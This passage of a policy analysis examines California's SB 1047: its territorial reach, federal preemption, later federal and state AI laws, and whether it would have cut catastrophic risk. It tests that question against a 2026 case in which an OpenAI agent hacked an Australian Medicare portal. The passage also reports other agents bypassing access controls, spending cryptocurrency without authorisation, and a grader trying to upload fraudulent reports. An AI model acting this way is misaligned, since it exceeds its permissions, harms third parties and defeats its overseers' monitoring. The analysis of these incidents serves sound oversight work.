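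In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener told Lofgren that doing business in California triggered the safety duties. The July text contained no such provision, and the California Legislature did not add one in August. The words "in the state" in the definition of critical infrastructure limited one kind of harm, but not which developers had duties.

Courts would probably have read the missing territorial limit into the bill. They presume that a California statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and they prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional. Andreessen Horowitz relied on the same presumption to argue that companies could avoid the bill by leaving the state. But selling a model to Californians is conduct in California, even if the seller is elsewhere. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the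 firm's claim about interstate commerce, because if a developer could have escaped the bill by moving to Texas, the bill would have placed little burden on developers in other states.

| What the Texas developer does | Would the bill probably have applied? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in California | Yes, at least to the release and the testing before it |
| Publishes weights that Californians download | Unclear, because the developer did not aim at any one state |
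| Uses the model only in its Texas offices | No |
| Trains in Texas on orders from a San Francisco head office | Yes |

The duties that began before training are the hardest to justify imposing on a Texas company, which may have no customers anywhere at that point. California could have avoided the problem by following the approach of its pork law and banning the sale in California of any model whose developer had not taken the required steps.

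In an August 19 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo warned that an open-weight model published in another state would still reach California through the internet. Leaving that publisher out of the bill would have protected Californians less and weakened the bill's case under *Pike*, while covering it would have protected them more but made the bill easier to challenge. This mattered less than it might have in 2024, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had their headquarters in California.

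Andreessen Horowitz also suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague. A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts demand the most precision from criminal laws. The objection was reasonable when the July text included a perjury clause, but it was weak against the final text, a civil law based mainly on "reasonable care", a standard judges have interpreted since the nineteenth century.

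Under Section 22609, the bill did not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Federal law overrides conflicting state law anyway, so this clause changed little. As of 2024, Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier models that could have displaced the bill. The bill also excused developers from requirements that strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a company building a model for the Pentagon could have followed its contract without violating the bill.

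### Is this a job for the federal government?

OpenAI's letter made a policy argument and did not claim that the bill was unconstitutional. It argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that the White House, the Commerce Department and the defence and intelligence agencies have the expertise to manage them. It also argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, both would end up with too few. OpenAI added that decisions about publishing weights involve export controls and investment rules, which are federal.

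Classified information strengthens OpenAI's argument, though OpenAI did not mention it. A state lawyer without a security clearance can't read intelligence about which groups are trying to build a weapon, or check a model's answers against secret nuclear designs. Later events also support OpenAI's point about expertise. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, they told the federal government first, not California.

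However, the bill did not depend on state officials having this knowledge. Developers would have done the testing, and they could have asked federal agencies for help. The bill required them to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up in 2023 to study and test advanced models, and from its parent agency, NIST. It also reserved one seat on the Board of Frontier Models for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

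States and the federal government already share the regulation of some hazards. Under a federal agreement, California has licensed most uses of radioactive material in hospitals and industry since 1962. But it may not set safety rules for nuclear reactors, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress had reserved that field for federal regulators. A state can therefore usefully regulate a hazard with security implications, and Congress can take over the most sensitive part, but only by passing a law.

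Lofgren and Eshoo had often defended California's right to make its own rules, including on privacy and clean air. They argued that the federal interest was greater this time, because AI crosses borders and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. They also wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such rules are a good idea whichever government regulates models, since controls on laboratory supplies can stop a criminal who has downloaded a foreign model. Six other House Democrats from California joined them in an August 15 letter to Newsom. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Lofgren told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

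There is also a democratic objection. A Texan who uses a model shaped by California's law can't vote for California's legislators. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar complaint in the pork case. But a Texan also has no say when a San Francisco company decides to skip a test, and most of the developers the bill would have covered were Californian.

Wiener's main reply was that Congress rarely acts. He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, it had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. That was an exaggeration, since Lofgren had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, though that law mostly organised research. Wiener had better examples in privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. California had passed laws on both while Congress had not. A federal appeals court upheld the net neutrality law in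 2022, partly because the responsible federal agency had given up its own authority to make such rules and so could not stop a state from making them.

Anthropic took a middle position in its August letter to Newsom. It thought federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act within the one to three years in which it expected serious misuse to become possible. Newsom partly agreed. He wrote in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, so his veto gave little support to the view that states should not regulate frontier AI.

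### What Washington did after the veto

Lofgren praised the veto in a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Members of Congress who had urged the veto had offered federal work as the alternative, and within days Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a message reminding them of this.

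Much of that work soon stopped. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. The order's requirements gave some support to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's August 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than four months after the veto. None of the three AI bills that OpenAI's letter had endorsed became law before the Congress considering them ended that same month. Those bills dealt with the federal safety institute, research computing and education, and would not have required OpenAI to test a model.

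In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models for national security risks through voluntary agreements with companies. SB 1047 referred to the institute by its old name, a small example of the risk a state takes when its law relies on a federal office. The bill would still have worked, because it also required developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standard-setting bodies.

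Congress came closest to acting in mid-2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senators tried tying a version of it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act that year, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. OpenAI had been willing to leave deepfakes to the states and had wanted Congress to take over the regulation of frontier AI, which Congress did not do.

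### The order against state laws

Trump tried again to curb state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes California as the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to bring the court challenges, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026).

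A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force had to challenge state laws in court. In April 2026 it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state law the order had named, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) says this was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be little use against SB 1047 or SB 53, because neither deals with how AI systems treat different groups.

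Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal campaign had some effect, but it did not stop other states. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

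### The bills of 2026

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The bills most relevant to SB 1047 combine federal safety duties with limits on state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

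In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. California had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

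Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that could go further than SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to go to a judge first. The Senate bill would also override state AI laws, but in September the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If the clause overriding state laws is vague, companies could use it to challenge laws that Congress never meant to override.

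The executive branch has also become more active. In November the Justice Department set up another task force, to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* covers a lawsuit that accuses the administration of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. If that description is accurate, federal experts are now doing some of the work OpenAI wanted from them, but the public can't tell what they require. SB 1047 would at least have made developers publish their safety plans.

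Lofgren was right that Washington would take an interest, but Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models more than two years after the veto, so Anthropic's doubt about the timing was justified. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections, which gave Democrats both chambers from January 2027, could lead to a federal standard. If SB 1047 had been in force, that standard could have replaced it, so California would have lost little by acting first. The delay shows that waiting for Congress meant having no rules for some time, but it does not show that California chose the right rules in 2024.

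### Fifty rulebooks or one?

OpenAI and the Chamber warned of a patchwork of state laws. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, though most bills never pass and few concern frontier developers.

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose complying with one state's safety law costs $5 million a year. If the other 49 states copy it and each adds $200,000 of paperwork, the total is $14.8 million. If every state demands a completely different set of tests and documents, the total is $250 million. Laws can also conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another. Such conflicts are more likely between rules about what a model may output on race or politics than between rules about safety plans.

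New York provides the best test so far. When its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, the bill resembled SB 1047 in banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, MultiState (2025) suggested that the two states might end up with similar rules, which could help the laws survive federal challenges. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after agreeing on changes that replaced much of it with SB 53's approach. The changes removed the release ban and adopted SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

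The two states' laws still differ. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, and New York also created an office to oversee developers. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the laws don't conflict. Opponents can fairly object that the stricter state in effect sets the deadline for the whole country, but this is far from fifty incompatible sets of rules. Still, two states are too few to show what would happen if twenty more passed their own laws.

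The California Legislature's *SB 53* addresses the patchwork problem. It lets California accept a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and it protects employees who report concerns to federal as well as state authorities. It also bars cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, apparently to keep the rules uniform within California.

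## Would the amended bill have made catastrophe less likely? The Medicare portal breach as a test

Even if California had the power to pass SB 1047, the bill was worth passing only if it would have prevented some harm. It could have done so by making carelessness expensive, requiring public safety plans, audits and incident reports, protecting whistleblowers, protecting models from theft, or letting a judge step in before anything went wrong. Each works only under certain conditions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and we can use that breach to test some of those conditions.

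### What carelessness would have cost

The company in the earlier example, which spends $150 million on computing to train a model, would have faced maximum civil penalties of $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Those are 3 and 9 percent of $500 million, the bill's minimum damage for a cyberattack without mass casualties. A court that found three separate violations behind the same disaster might have imposed $105 million, only about a fifth of that damage.

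Suppose, to use invented figures, that a precaution costs $2 million a year and removes a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $500 million disaster. It prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year, so it is well worth the money. But a developer that cares only about profit will compare the $2 million with what it expects to pay if it does nothing:

expected payment = chance of disaster × chance of being held liable × (damages + penalty)

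If the developer had only the $15 million penalty to fear, it would expect to pay $150,000 at most and would skip the precaution. But the Attorney General could also seek damages. If they covered the whole loss, a developer certain to lose in court would expect to pay $5.15 million. With damages that large, the precaution saves the developer money if its chance of being held liable is above about 39 percent.

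The real chance might well be lower. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, and the state would have had to prove that the developer broke a duty and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The final text, in AGORA's copy, also allowed "monetary damages" without specifying whose losses counted. If a court had counted only the state's own losses, everyone else would have had to sue under ordinary law.

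Ordinary law already allowed such suits, so the bill's benefit is only the deterrence it added. Suppose a careless developer had a 30 percent chance of being held liable under existing law. It would expect to pay $1.5 million and would skip the $2 million precaution. If the bill's written protocols and test records raised the chance to 50 percent, it would expect to pay about $2.6 million and would take the precaution. Anthropic made roughly this argument to Newsom in August 2024, writing that the bill clarified existing tort law and tied a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if executives think carefully about lawsuits that will probably never happen.

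As Weil argued, deterrence works worst for disasters too large for a company to pay for. For example, a developer might be able to pay $5 billion before going bankrupt and face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. Removing that risk would be worth $50 million a year to society. But with a 50 percent chance of being held liable, the developer would expect to lose only $2.5 million a year, so it would have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the precaution is worth. The bill didn't require developers to carry insurance, which might have narrowed the gap. Strict liability wouldn't have closed it, because a company can't pay more than it has under any standard.

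### Plans, audits and whistleblowers

A published safety plan reduces risk if somebody reads it, notices a weak or broken promise, and can do something about it. California's experience with SB 53 suggests that people do read the plans, although outsiders can see only what a company publishes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had already accused OpenAI over an earlier model, alleged that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

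Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 1047 would have given an auditor access to the unredacted plan and required a public report listing any violations found.

An audit would have lowered risk only if the auditor knew what to look for and was willing to annoy the developer, which would have chosen and paid it. The state's binding rules for auditors weren't due until January 1, 2027, a year after audits were to begin, and developers wouldn't have had to follow an auditor's recommendations. Still, a developer that ignored a published warning would have had a hard time claiming after an accident that it had taken reasonable care.

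Whistleblowing depends on an employee knowing about a danger and trusting the law to protect them. SB 1047 would have protected employees who went to the Attorney General and required an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to whoever had raised a concern. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, SB 53 protects fewer such employees because late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

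Anthropic thought SB 1047's whistleblower provisions were so broad that people could abuse them, and companies might have spent some time on weak complaints. But unlike the bill's other tools, whistleblowing places almost no burden on companies when nobody has anything to report, and it doesn't depend on a settled science of testing.

### Thieves and judges

A duty to protect weights reduces risk only if it makes developers' security better than it would be anyway. A company already has a strong reason to guard a model that cost $150 million to train. But if a criminal steals the model and uses it to attack a hospital, the company loses some sales while the hospital bears the damage, so without a legal duty the company will probably spend too little on security. The duty would have covered the months when only the developer's staff could use the model.

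The bill required developers to assess a model and add safeguards even before using it in-house, for example to write their own software. This was a strength, because a model can do harm without being sold. California alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. But the bill exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so a developer could have kept a model outside these duties for months.

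A court order before harm could help with any of these dangers. The Attorney General would have had to learn of the problem in time, convince a judge that the developer was breaking the law, and ask for something the developer knew how to do. A developer ordered to keep a model off the internet would know what to do, but one ordered to make the model safe might not, because nobody may know how.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

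Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

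OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI says that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

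OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The Australian side was slow too. Staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

### Would the 72-hour duty have applied?

The reporting duty had no exemption for training or evaluation, and OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, but it was probably large enough for the bill to cover the model.

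The breach also resembles one of the events on the bill's list, a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so OpenAI would not have been very convincing if it had argued that a training run has no user, or that the agent was simply doing its research.

However, the bill counted an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The state would have argued that a model that hacked a government server for routine research might also hack a power company. OpenAI could have answered that the breach revealed this danger without increasing it, since the model was just as dangerous the day before. It could have added that the agent did little known damage and that a statistics website in Australia is not vital infrastructure in California. The state's better argument is that the controls meant to contain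 the agent failed, which did increase the risk while the failure lasted. But the state would still have needed to connect that failure to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the breach under the bill's wording.

It would also have had little financial reason to report a doubtful case, because failing to report could lead to a civil penalty only if the failure itself caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

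If SB 1047 had required a report, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about August 15, 26 days before OpenAI's email. SB 53's 15-day deadline would also have fallen two weeks before the email, if the breach had qualified. The definition of an incident therefore mattered more in this case than the choice between 72 hours and 15 days.

The report would have gone to California's Attorney General, not to Australia. Nothing in the bill required a developer to tell the victim, or the state to warn a foreign government. SB 53 doesn't fill this gap. It allows California to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Any warning to Australia would have depended on a California official deciding to give one.

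The table applies the bill's other tools to the same breach.

| Tool | Likely effect on the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Liability | Weak, because the known damage was small |
| Public safety plan | Might have included a promise about containing agents that outsiders could hold OpenAI to |
| Audit | Could have found weak monitoring, if the auditor had looked for it before June |
| Whistleblowers | Security staff could have gone to the Attorney General in August, but not before anyone knew |
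| Security against theft | None, because nobody stole the model |
| Court order | Too late for this breach, but perhaps in time for a later one |

### The incidents OpenAI didn't notice

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of models misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company generally didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on June 26, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

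A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident can't produce an early warning if the developer isn't monitoring for incidents. It may even slightly discourage monitoring. SB 1047 limited this problem by also having the deadline run from when a developer had facts that should have made it suspicious. But the bill never specifically required developers to monitor a model's behaviour during training, though an auditor might have treated monitoring as part of reasonable care.

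Monitoring can fail too. In the hospital data case, an automated grader (a model that scores another model's work) marked some of the agent's responses as correct and didn't consistently flag the hacking. On October 6, a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found.

OpenAI has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. On September 16, it announced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI took these steps without SB 1047 in force, which helps the sceptics' case, but it acted only after the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed it.

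Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what counts. The state's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control during testing, about four times the number of cases on OpenAI's page in October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but a legal definition would at least have let outsiders compare them.

### Had the August amendments gutted the bill?

Some supporters of stricter rules had a good argument that the August amendments weakened the bill too much. Under the narrower penalties, a developer that wrote a careless plan or skipped its tests would have faced little more than a court order until something went wrong. And without the dedicated regulator, incident reports would have gone to lawyers who might not have understood them.

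"Gutted" overstates how much the amendments weakened SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", and that SB 1047 would have scored higher because it banned dangerous releases, required audits and created a regulatory board. The final text still had all three provisions, though its board had a smaller role than the regulator in the July text. The amended bill was therefore more than a disclosure law, but a score for what a law requires isn't evidence that it would have prevented accidents.

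Anthropic preferred the halfway version to the July text because it wanted to rely more on liability than on enforcement before harm occurred. But it warned Newsom that with transparency alone, a company could announce very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The earlier end of that range was August 2026.

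Anthropic's approach suits a disaster that a company can pay for. In the $50 billion example, liability gives the developer far too little reason to be careful, so the state needs some way to act earlier. The incidents of 2026 also support the critics on this point. Those incidents showed that a leading developer had repeatedly lost control of its agents, but they caused too little harm for the threat of a large damages award to matter much. Rules that apply before harm occurs are the natural way to deal with such near misses.

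Still, the original bill wouldn't necessarily have dealt with them. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of the narrower SB 53. SB 1047 would have given California more tools, but the definition of a reportable incident would have been a problem in the Medicare case no matter who received the reports. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has moved towards Wiener's position. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

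Sceptics such as Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz doubted that the bill would do much good. It might also have done harm. An auditor could have approved a developer's safeguards in January 2026, five months before its agents broke out, and made the public less watchful. Compliance might have taken up the time of the few people who knew how to make models safer. Anthropic feared that clumsy rules would turn people against safety regulation in general, and it blamed the bill's supporters for underrating this risk until very late.

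These harms are plausible, but most look small. A false audit would be worse than no audit only if people relied on it, and the bill left the developer responsible whatever its auditor said. The claim that the bill would have done nothing is also hard to defend, since the bill would have given California information that it was still trying to get from OpenAI by subpoena in November 2026.

### What the bill couldn't reach

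The bill's narrow reach limited its effect more than its penalties did. A criminal who can't get help from a covered model can wait until a free model below the bill's thresholds is as capable. Defenders can fix weaknesses in the meantime, but only if someone tells them what to fix.

California could only partly have enforced the bill against foreign developers, even those whose models exceeded its thresholds. A Chinese company that offered a covered model to Californians would probably have had duties under the bill, but the state's Attorney General could hardly have inspected the company's records in Beijing, and would have struggled to collect a penalty if it had no American assets.

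### How large an effect?

Nobody can measure how much the bill would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe, but a rough calculation shows what an estimate depends on. Suppose the developers the bill could reach account for 60 percent of the risk, and its duties would have cut their share by 10 percent. Total risk would then fall by 6 percent. If the bill also pushed some users and developers towards less careful companies, and so raised the other 40 percent of the risk by 5 percent, that would add back 2 percentage points, leaving a net reduction of 4 percent.

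In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, a law was assumed to reduce the risk by 10 percent. If it reduced the risk by 4 percent instead, it would save an average of four lives a year, worth about $52 million, against compliance costs of $50 million. If the bill could affect 90 percent of the risk and caused no shift to less careful companies, it would be worth $117 million. If it could affect 60 percent of the risk, reduced that portion by only 5 percent, and caused the same shift to less careful companies as in the 4 percent estimate, it would be worth $13 million.

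These inputs are all guesses, but the Medicare case favours the lower half of the range for the bill as written. Its reporting duty probably wouldn't have applied, its financial threat was weak and its auditor would have needed luck to catch the problem. The argument for a higher figure is that officials could have learned from the bill's results. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If an audit or a whistleblower had revealed in early 2026 that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its agents, California might have required better containment before the attack on Hugging Face, and other states might have copied it. The evidence supports a small reduction in risk, with a modest chance of a larger one if officials had acted on what they learned.
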